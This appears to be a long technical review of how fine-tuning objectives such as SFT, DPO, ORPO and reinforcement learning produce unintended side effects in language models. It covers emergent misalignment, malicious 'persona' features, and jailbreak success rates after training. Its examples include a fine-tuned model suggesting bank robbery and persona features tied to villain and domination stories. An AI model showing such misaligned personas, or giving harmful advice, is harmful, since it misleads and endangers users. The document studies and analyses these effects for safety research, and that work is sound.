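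Fine-tuning may damage alignment even when its first updates avoid the weight directions that matter for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) shows that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still move training into those directions. Under the conditions set out in the paper, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. Methods that check only the first steps of training would miss this.

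### Overlap in language models

There is some evidence of a similar pattern in language models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how fine-tuning 32-billion-weight Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code shifted their activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. They reconstructed the shifts on the test prompts from the 128 main directions of the shifts on the training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstructed and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

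Test prompts whose activations in the original model resembled those of the training prompts shifted in more similar ways. This resemblance accounted for 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked in the middle of the network, but only 26% in the last layer. Random directions accounted for less than 5% in both places. This is not a direct test of the theorem, because the measure uses activations instead of gradients and the averages cover only three combinations of model, training data and test.

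Zhang and colleagues also used the original model's activations on each test prompt to predict how harmless the answer would be after fine-tuning, and these predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation. Much of the rest presumably depends on the training data.

### Persona features

Overlap can explain why unrelated answers change, but not why the new answers resemble those of a recognisable character. For example, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, models learn many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features that represent the malicious characters, because this makes the training answers more probable. These features also affect answers on other subjects.

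A larger linear example shows why training might favour a shared feature. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with one feature of its own and one feature that all inputs share. Every feature has the value 1, and training has to raise each example's output by 1. A fully selective update would raise the 100 individual weights by 1 each and leave the shared weight alone, so its length would be 10. The smallest update raises the shared weight by 0.99 and each individual weight by 0.01, and its length is just under 1. Gradient descent finds this smallest update, which also raises the output for every unrelated input by 0.99. With a single training example, the shared weight would rise by only 0.5, so in this model, training on more examples of the same behaviour changes unrelated outputs more.

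Real models may behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models learn general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to one subject.

The main evidence for persona features comes from interventions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a dictionary of 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. It then added each feature to the original GPT-4o's activations. Some of these features made the model misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models' activations made those models less misaligned. The strongest was the toxic persona feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others concerned sarcasm.

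*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models, and steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

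The default-persona features that training on bad advice weakens also affect misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), the feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of every assistant message. Restoring its activity reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Weakening such features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but losing them does not seem to be enough to cause it.

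### Is the persona a cause or a by-product?

The interventions show that persona features can produce misalignment, but they don't show that training spreads misalignment through those features. Nadaf contrasts two accounts. On the inference account, bad answers are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, so training shifts the model's general representation of the author. On the accumulation account, the updates that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. The inference account predicts that the link between narrow and broad behaviour exists before fine-tuning, and that bad advice on several subjects has a stronger effect than the same amount of bad advice on one subject.

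To test this, Nadaf looked for a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and again after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this for four subjects, and the resulting subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

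Nadaf then removed the subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results support the prediction that the link exists before fine-tuning.

However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and its score on the narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention therefore did not make training more selective, because the side effects shrank but the model no longer learned the target task. The narrow-task score and the measure of broad misalignment also came from the same alignment ratings, so they were bound to move together to some extent. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning instead eliminated only 36%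 of the misalignment, so there may be other causes.

The evidence for the prediction about several subjects is weaker. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one subject. But this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). A more sensitive measure, the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers, rose by 128 nats. Training on a similar mixture of harmless data raised it by 115 nats, so the bad advice did not cause most of the rise.

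Other results are evidence against the idea that a single persona controls all emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes two copies of the same 32-billion-weight OLMo model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's misalignment direction from that model made it less misaligned, but removing the same direction from the insecure-code model made it more misaligned. Changing the format of the training data from requests for advice to coding tasks, or the reverse, also reduced misalignment, although the content stayed the same.

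Blocking known features may not prevent misalignment if training continues long enough. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that limiting how much selected features could change during fine-tuning prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but that it returned with further training. This fits the geometrical explanation, in which training can make any change that reduces the loss.

Quick recovery from misalignment is also ambiguous evidence that the retraining reversed a single internal change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 35 training steps on secure code almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly rapid recovery in its own models was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still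 describes the cause of misalignment's broad spread as contested.

The two explanations are compatible, since a persona feature that affects many answers is one reason their gradients might overlap. But most of the evidence for the persona explanation comes from training on deliberately bad data. For the developer who wants to remove compliments, the shared feature might be warmth, and no experiment described here shows that removing compliments through training would change it.

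### Does gentler training help?

If training can reach several solutions that fit the examples equally well, a different learning schedule (how the size of the training steps changes over time) might lead to a more selective one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests 29 schedules on a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, trained on risky financial advice. Some schedules reduce the step size smoothly, while others repeatedly raise and lower it.

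Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better alignment on unrelated questions than the other. They recorded the largest difference in alignment within any such pair. A large difference would suggest that one schedule had produced a more selective solution. The table shows these differences in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest difference in alignment | Largest difference in harmlessness |
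|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent-misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Questions about harm | 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

With only 24 questions, some schedules appeared much better than others, but the differences nearly disappeared in larger tests. Training loss predicted misalignment much better than the choice of schedule did. On the 320 questions about harm, the correlation between training loss and the alignment score was 0.84, and models with lower loss tended to be less aligned. The test covers only one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules may not have reached meaningfully different solutions.

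*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reaches a similar conclusion about the loss of general capabilities. Under fixed training conditions, many methods for stabilising training changed only how quickly a model moved along the same curve of task loss against general performance. Two models whose weights had moved equally far could also lose very different amounts of general capability. Improving on the curve required changing the directions of the weight updates, as the two-input example would suggest.

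Schreiber and Goldstein report more hopeful results for gentler training. They saved checkpoints while training open models on insecure code and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, this checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93% by step 8 of 40, before its alignment deteriorated. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default preserved 97.7% of task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

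The two sets of results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues compared runs by training loss, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein measured whether the model could do the task. A model may write insecure code reliably while its loss is still falling, since a lower loss also requires it to match the exact wording of the examples. Stopping once the model writes insecure code reliably avoids further training that adds little to the target behaviour but may increase the side effects.

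The type of data matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after 39% of task progress on average, and stopping early enough to avoid it never preserved 90% of task performance. Training on risky financial advice may have the same effect, which would also help explain why no schedule worked for Zhang and colleagues.

The developer removing compliments could stop training at the first checkpoint that meets the 5% target. This would help if the chatbot becomes curt only after it has stopped giving compliments, but not if both changes happen together.

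## How do common training objectives compare?

The two-input example suggests that training is selective only if the objective specifies which behaviour to preserve. Common objectives differ in how much of that behaviour they specify.

The formulas below use the compliment example. For a given prompt, the developer wants y⁺, an answer without the opening compliment, rather than y⁻, an answer with it. As before, new(y) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, and old(y) is its probability under the reference model. L is the loss that training minimises.

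### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT uses only the wanted answer:

L_SFT = −ln new(y⁺) = −Σₜ ln new(token t of y⁺ | prompt and earlier tokens).

The SFT loss falls whenever any token of the example answer becomes more probable, so on the training prompts it rewards the copywriter's style along with the missing compliment. It doesn't specify how the model should respond to any other prompt.

The SFT loss also has no term for the unwanted answer. Training on direct openings makes opening compliments rarer only because the probabilities of all openings must add up to one. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on only the preferred answers from a set of human comparisons. The rejected answers also became more probable, presumably because both kinds of answer share topics and a conversational style.

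### Direct preference optimization

DPO uses both answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an objective used in reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward r(y) minus a penalty on drift, β × KL(new, old). The best possible model under that objective is

new(y) = old(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln( new(y)/old(y) ) + β ln Z. The derivation assumes that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The loss is the negative logarithm of the remaining expression:

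L_DPO = −ln σ( β × [ ln( new(y⁺)/old(y⁺) ) − ln( new(y⁻)/old(y⁻) ) ] ).

DPO trains a model to widen the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the reference model. Whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels, so if they differ only in whether they include a compliment, DPO does little to change vocabulary or length directly.

The DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻, so both can fall together without affecting it. Suppose the reference model gives y⁺ a log-probability of −41 and y⁻ one of −40. Training might move them to −39 and −58, or to −59 and −78. The gap changes by 20 nats in both cases, so the loss is the same (0.13 if β is 0.1, down from 0.69 before training). But in the second case, the preferred answer has become about 66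 million times less probable.

If the dataset compared every possible pair of answers, the gaps would determine all the probabilities, since probabilities add up to one. With only one pair per prompt, the lost probability can go to any answer outside the dataset. For example, the chatbot might stop giving compliments and open with a curt "No." instead.

### Why both answers can become less probable

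In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. Their explanation is simplest when each answer is a single token. A model scores a token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector, number by number, and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, this difference contains little of what they share, and the move may raise a third token's score more than the preferred token's.

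In the invented example below, the model should learn to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their vectors is (0, 1), and training moves the internal state from (1, 0) to (1, 6).

| Token | Vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (5, 1) | 5 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Never (rejected) | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
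| Yes | (−5, 3) | −5 | 13 | 0.00002 | 0.88 |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 6 nats, as DPO requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes". With β at 0.1, the loss would still push to widen the gap at 71% of its initial strength.

Real models can behave the same way. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on single prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement is harmless if an equally good answer gains the probability. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained most of what it lost.

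The researchers also tried to make two chat models refuse dangerous requests more often. They sampled two answers to each request and labelled refusals as preferred, but for more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers worked even better.

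Similarity here depends on the model's internal states. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of these states over the tokens of each answer, the measure is

score = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺.

Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement, but the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it. This could be a problem for the developer removing compliments. If y⁻ is y⁺ with a compliment in front, and the compliment hardly affects the states for the rest of the answer, then S⁻ is S⁺ plus the compliment's own states, C, and the score reduces to S⁺ · C. Over 99% of such products were positive in Llama-3-8B on a standard dataset, so the score would probably be positive too. A pair that differs only in the compliment might therefore make both answers less probable.

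Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how DPO changed the log-probabilities of different answers in a model with 410 million parameters. Preferred answers fell by 11.90 nats and rejected ones by 26.35, so the gap between them grew by 14.45. Unrelated answers fell by 27.55 nats, more than the rejected ones, while the outputs that were already most probable rose by 5.85. The researchers attribute this to DPO continuing to push down rejected answers that are already very improbable.

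Once DPO starts lowering the probability of a preferred answer, the decline tends to continue. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

Some variants of DPO set a target for how far the probabilities should move. IPO aims for a finite gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and Cal-DPO ties the log-ratios to fixed values. In the experiment by Mouiche and Bahi, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by only about 1 nat with IPO and rose by about 1 nat with Cal-DPO. But the gap grew by only 8.48 nats with IPO and 7.77 nats with Cal-DPO, so part of their advantage may come from learning the preference less strongly.

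### Adding a term to SFT

Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT with a penalty on the rejected answer:

L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ ln σ( ln( odds(y⁺)/odds(y⁻) ) ), with odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)).

P(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so long answers don't score badly just for their length. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. In the compliment example, ORPO would make the complimentary answer less likely while the SFT term kept the direct one probable. But ORPO would still teach the copywriter's style, and it has no reference model to limit changes in behaviour on other prompts.

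KL-regularised SFT does use the reference model:

L_KL = L_SFT + λ × KL(new, old).

A loss to be minimised must add the KL divergence, whereas Rafailov and colleagues subtract it from a reward they want to maximise. In the first section's example, removing the compliment contributed 0.70 nats of divergence and the small shifts in wording contributed another 4. The penalty applies to both, but it is almost six times as large for the shifts, so a well-chosen λ would discourage most of them. The penalty would probably also leave a few more compliments in place, and it protects behaviour only on the prompts where the developer computes it.

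### Six objectives with matched settings

In *Objective Matters* (January 2026), Vennemeyer and colleagues compared these four objectives with inoculation prompting and conditional fine-tuning. They ran most experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated some on four other models with 2 billion to 9 billion weights. Every run used the same LoRA settings, learning rate and batch size, and stopped after a fixed number of training tokens, between 25,000 and 800,000. The developer removing compliments would be near the top of this range, since 3,000 answers of 200 tokens come to 600,000 tokens.

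The models trained on school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering, law or cybersecurity. The researchers measured three outcomes:

- skill, as accuracy in mathematics and engineering and as a judge model's score in law and cybersecurity
- attack success, the rate at which five kinds of jailbreak got harmful answers out of the model
- Dark Triad traits, as the average probability the model gave to the answers that a narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic character would choose.

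With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the objective made little difference to attack success, which depended more on the model. By 400,000 tokens, the results had begun to cluster by objective. Attack success rose most steeply with SFT and DPO as training continued. ORPO had the lowest attack success rate on GSM8K at large budgets but learned the task more slowly. At 800,000 tokens, the inoculated model solved 73.5% of the GSM8K problems and had an attack success rate of 9.3%, while the ORPO model solved 60.0% and had a rate of 8.7%.

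Dark Triad scores mostly stayed within the margin of error until training reached 400,000 tokens. After that, they rose clearly with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, and most with SFT. With ORPO and KL regularisation, they did not drift significantly at any token count. The training data in this test were correct solutions to mathematics problems, so the drift did not come from bad advice or harmful content. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias remained fairly stable, which suggests a specific change rather than a general decline. Training on law caused less drift than training on mathematics.

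Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesize that ORPO's SFT term anchors the model while the contrastive term keeps safe and unsafe answers apart.

### Does the comparison support its conclusion?

The training data were not fully matched across methods. DPO and ORPO used pairs whose rejected answers included unsafe ones, while SFT received no explicit safety signal, so ORPO's low attack success may come partly from extra safety training. The unsafe answers can't fully explain the result, since DPO had them too and did poorly, but the experiment can't separate the effect of ORPO's formula from the effect of its data. The choice of pairs does matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that ORPO with reversed preference labels made models less safe than any other method they tested did.

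The average attack success rates also don't match the summary well. The table shows them as percentages, with 95% margins, across all five jailbreaks and all training budgets.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
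| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised SFT | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

In mathematics, KL regularisation has the highest attack success, and its interval does not overlap with SFT's, although the paper concludes that it limits the growth of this vulnerability. Averaging over budgets could hide a benefit that appears only in long training, but if the objectives barely differ in short training, it could not make KL regularisation look worse than SFT. Inoculation prompting also averages worse than SFT in mathematics, so its advantage against jailbreaks is less general than the paper's summary suggests. In the other three subjects, the differences between objectives are within the margins of error.

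ORPO has the lowest average attack success rate in mathematics, 6.8%, but its rate at 800,000 tokens, the largest budget, was 8.7%. If both figures cover the same jailbreaks, its rate was higher at that budget than its average at smaller ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ORPO halts the rise in attack success.

The printed formulas add to the uncertainty because they leave it unclear exactly which losses the experiment compared. The KL regularisation formula subtracts the divergence from the loss, which would reward drift instead of penalising it. The DPO formula omits the reference model, so it would reward preferences the model already had. The ORPO formula uses the same difference of log-probabilities as the DPO formula, where the original method uses an odds ratio. These may be misprints that did not affect the code.

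The KL penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. A drift of 4.7 nats, as in the compliment illustration, would add only 0.0047 to the loss. By comparison, the SFT loss on a 200-token answer is 71 nats even if the model gives every token a probability of 0.7. Training should therefore be almost identical to plain SFT, and it is hard to see how the penalty could have prevented the persona drift that SFT caused. The implementation may have differed from the description, or the difference in drift may have another cause.

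Finally, the comparison of personas matches the objectives on training tokens, not on task accuracy. ORPO solved 13.5 percentage points fewer problems than inoculation prompting at 800,000 tokens, and Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the gains from KL regularisation as conservative. ORPO and KL regularisation, the two objectives without significant drift, may have changed the persona less partly because the model learned less. A fairer test would compare Dark Triad scores between checkpoints with the same accuracy.

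The study is still useful evidence that persona drift can follow training on harmless data and that short training runs may not reveal it, but it is weak evidence that ORPO or KL regularisation prevents the drift.

### When an SFT term is not enough

A more controlled experiment shows that an SFT term can preserve the preferred answers while other skills deteriorate. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about company filings. The loss was length-normalised DPO plus half the SFT loss, a combination similar in form to ORPO except that it keeps the reference model. Some pairs favoured a detailed analysis over a version without its figures and dates, and others favoured the correct software tool over a wrong one. The table shows average accuracy over eight training runs.

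| Task | In the preference data? | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | No | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Write a request to a software tool | Yes | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | No | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

The preferred answers kept almost the same probability, and at least 96% of the growth in the gap came from the rejected ones becoming less probable. Performance on the sorting task still got worse. When the gap had reached almost half its final size, the models invented category names, such as one for a company's total revenues, in about 20% of their answers. By the end, they invented names less often but chose the wrong category more often.

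Scoring can make a change in answer format look like a loss of accuracy. On the extraction task, accuracy appeared to fall to 61.6% midway through training because many models had begun to write "1" instead of "Item 1", or the reverse. When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%.

Yuan suggests that performance fell most on the sorting task because its one-label answers least resemble the long analyses in the training pairs, though three tasks are too few to establish this. The experiment also had no run without the SFT term, so it does not show whether that term reduced the damage. For the developer removing compliments, stable probabilities for the example answers would not guarantee that the chatbot had kept its other skills.

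### Correcting a change of style

SFT and DPO can also be compared on a problem closer to the compliment example. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that asking a model for one style often changes another. In everyday conversations, for instance, six of eight models became less professional when instructed in the system prompt to be friendly. The researchers then tried to correct such changes. They call the requested style (here, friendliness) the main feature and the unintentionally changed style (professionalism) the side feature.

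They tested four methods:

- Prompting asked for both styles, as in "friendly but professional", or told the model to avoid the side feature if it had become too strong.
- Steering added the side feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it.
- SFT trained the model on its own answers to the longer prompt.
- DPO used the same answers as the preferred ones and the model's answers to the original prompt as the rejected ones.

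After SFT or DPO, the model was again prompted only for the main feature. A judge model compared each answer with one written without any style request, so a win rate of 50% means no difference in that style.

Cho and colleagues average the results for prompting over 16 combinations of model and conversation type, but they average the results for the other methods over 12 because they could not train or steer two of the models. The table uses those 12 combinations for every method.

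| Method | Change in main feature (points) | Improvement in side feature (points) | Main feature lost | Side feature corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −17 | +32 | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Steering | −22 | +19 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| DPO | −27 | +30 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| SFT | −22 | +27 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

"Lost" means the main feature's win rate fell to 50% or below, and "corrected" means the side feature's win rate ended on the wanted side of 50%. For every 10 points of improvement in the side feature, the main feature fell by about 5 points with prompting, 8 with SFT, 9 with DPO and 11 with steering.

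Prompting had an advantage because it produced the answers that SFT and DPO learned from, so the comparison between SFT and DPO is more informative. In everyday conversations with Qwen3.5-9B, the request for friendliness gave win rates of 94% for friendliness and 15% for professionalism. The longer prompt changed these to 77% and 58%. SFT came close, with 70% and 62%, but DPO far overshot, with 43% and 89%. The DPO model was more professional than the answers it learned from, and less friendly than it would have been without any request for friendliness.

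This fits the formulas, since the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the example answers, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. If the developer used DPO to remove compliments, the chatbot might overshoot in the same way and become colder than any of the example answers.

DPO did not always overshoot. In Gemma-4-31B, it raised professionalism only from 16% to 17%, while friendliness fell from 97% to 77%. Training conditions may explain some of the variation, because the researchers updated all the weights of Qwen3.5-9B but trained only a LoRA adapter for the larger Gemma model. They also tried only one setting per method for each model, so each result is a single point rather than a trade-off curve. An earlier DPO checkpoint from Qwen3.5-9B might have matched SFT's professionalism, and comparing friendliness at that point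 would show which objective was more selective.

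## Does training on the model's own answers limit side effects?

To avoid also teaching the chatbot the copywriter's style, the developer can train it on its own answers instead of the copywriter's. Researchers call this on-policy training, because in reinforcement learning a model's "policy" is the distribution from which it samples its answers. Off-policy training uses answers from another source, such as a person or a different model.

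On-policy training often preserves a model's skills better than SFT on outside answers does. There is much less evidence on whether it also preserves the model's persona, and some of that evidence is discouraging.

### Reweighting answers the model already gives

SFT raises the probability of whatever answers the developer supplies, however improbable the reference model found them. Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, sample answers from the model in training, score them, and minimise

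L_RL = −E[ A(y) × ln new(y) ], with y drawn from the new model.

The advantage A(y) is positive for answers that score above the average for the same prompt and negative for those that score below it. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

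This loss includes only answers that the model samples, so training mostly shifts probability between answers the model already gives. In an example with invented probabilities, suppose the chatbot has four ways to open an answer, and two training methods both remove every compliment.

| Opening | Reference model | Own answers, rescaled | Copywriter's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What a great question!" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
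| Straight into the answer | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Sure." | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0 |
| "In short:" | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1 |
| KL(new, old) | | 0.92 nats | 4.6 nats |

The third column drops the compliment and rescales the other openings so that they add up to one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that this is the closest possible change. If P is the probability that the reference model gives a rewarded answer (here 0.40), any distribution q over rewarded answers satisfies

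KL(q, old) = ln(1/P) + KL(q, rescaled).

The first term is the same for every q, and the second is zero only if q is the rescaled distribution. The copywriter's answers add 3.7 nats more than was needed to remove the compliments.

With a reward of 1 or 0, policy-gradient training amounts to repeatedly rescaling the current model's distribution in this way and fitting the weights to the result. Under idealised conditions, this converges to the closest fully rewarded distribution that the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

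### Learning a new skill without losing old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this tendency on four tasks. For three of them, they trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For the fourth, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward for success and no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts with answers from other sources, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

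The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and drew a curve for each method showing the trade-off between performance on the new task and performance on earlier tasks. For the language models, the earlier tasks were six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For the robot, they were opening and closing drawers.

Earlier skills stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved with reinforcement learning, but deteriorated with SFT. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of earlier skills. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some earlier skills at moderate accuracy on the new task but lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

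*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference in a 7-billion-weight vision-language model trained on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on each task was an average of 10.4 points below its best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. Another on-policy method, ReMax, lowered it to 35.4%, so on-policy training did not always protect general knowledge.

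This comparison is less well controlled than the one in *RL's Razor*. SFT used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement-learning methods, and the methods did not improve performance equally on every task. For example, accuracy on questions about pathology images rose from 21.8% to 62.2% with SFT but only to 41.3% with GRPO. GRPO's advantage may come partly from changing the model less on the target task.

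### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. They needed hundreds of complete training runs, so they built a small test with images. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so many different distributions over labels were equally accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

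The best predictor of forgetting was KL(old, new), measured on the new task. When the researchers plotted forgetting against it, the results for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve (R² = 0.96). KL(new, old) did nearly as well (R² = 0.93), but measures of how far the weights or activations had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, a curve based on KL(old, new) had a lower R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute partly to noisier measurements.

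A developer can therefore get some warning of lost skills without testing every skill. But KL(old, new) averages over the answers the old model would give, so it also grows when training deliberately removes one of those answers. Cutting the compliment from 60% of answers to 0.1% instead of 5% raises the divergence from 1.14 to 3.5 nats, even if nothing else changes. These figures, too, are comparable only between models that succeed equally on the target.

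To check whether the divergence itself mattered, the researchers constructed ideal training data for the digit network. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the original network's, then sampled labels from it for SFT. The network forgot less after this "oracle" SFT than after reinforcement learning. In another check, SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. The advantage of reinforcement learning thus seems to come from the distribution the model learns, which it can also learn through SFT if the developer can find suitable data. However, the oracle result comes only from the digit network, and nobody can calculate the oracle distribution for a language model's open-ended answers.

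### Are negative examples responsible?

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of answers that score badly. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues hold that these negative examples explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Shenfeld's team tested this explanation by training the Qwen model on chemistry with four objectives.

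| Objective | Source of answers | Uses wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |

SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. In 1–0 Reinforce, the model samples answers throughout training and learns only from the correct ones, which is equivalent to SFT on those answers. 1–0 Reinforce caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much as SFT. At least for this task and model, forgetting therefore depended more on where the answers came from than on whether training used wrong ones.

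In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues argue instead that GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT because it skips uninformative updates. If all of a model's answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the prompt causes no update. SFT still trains the model towards the supplied answer, even when the task is far beyond the model's ability.

The four-objective test does not rule this out. 1–0 Reinforce also learns nothing from a prompt that the model always gets wrong, and its updates average out to zero on a prompt that the model always gets right. Both on-policy methods sample from the model and skip uninformative prompts, so separating the effects of the two would require another experiment.

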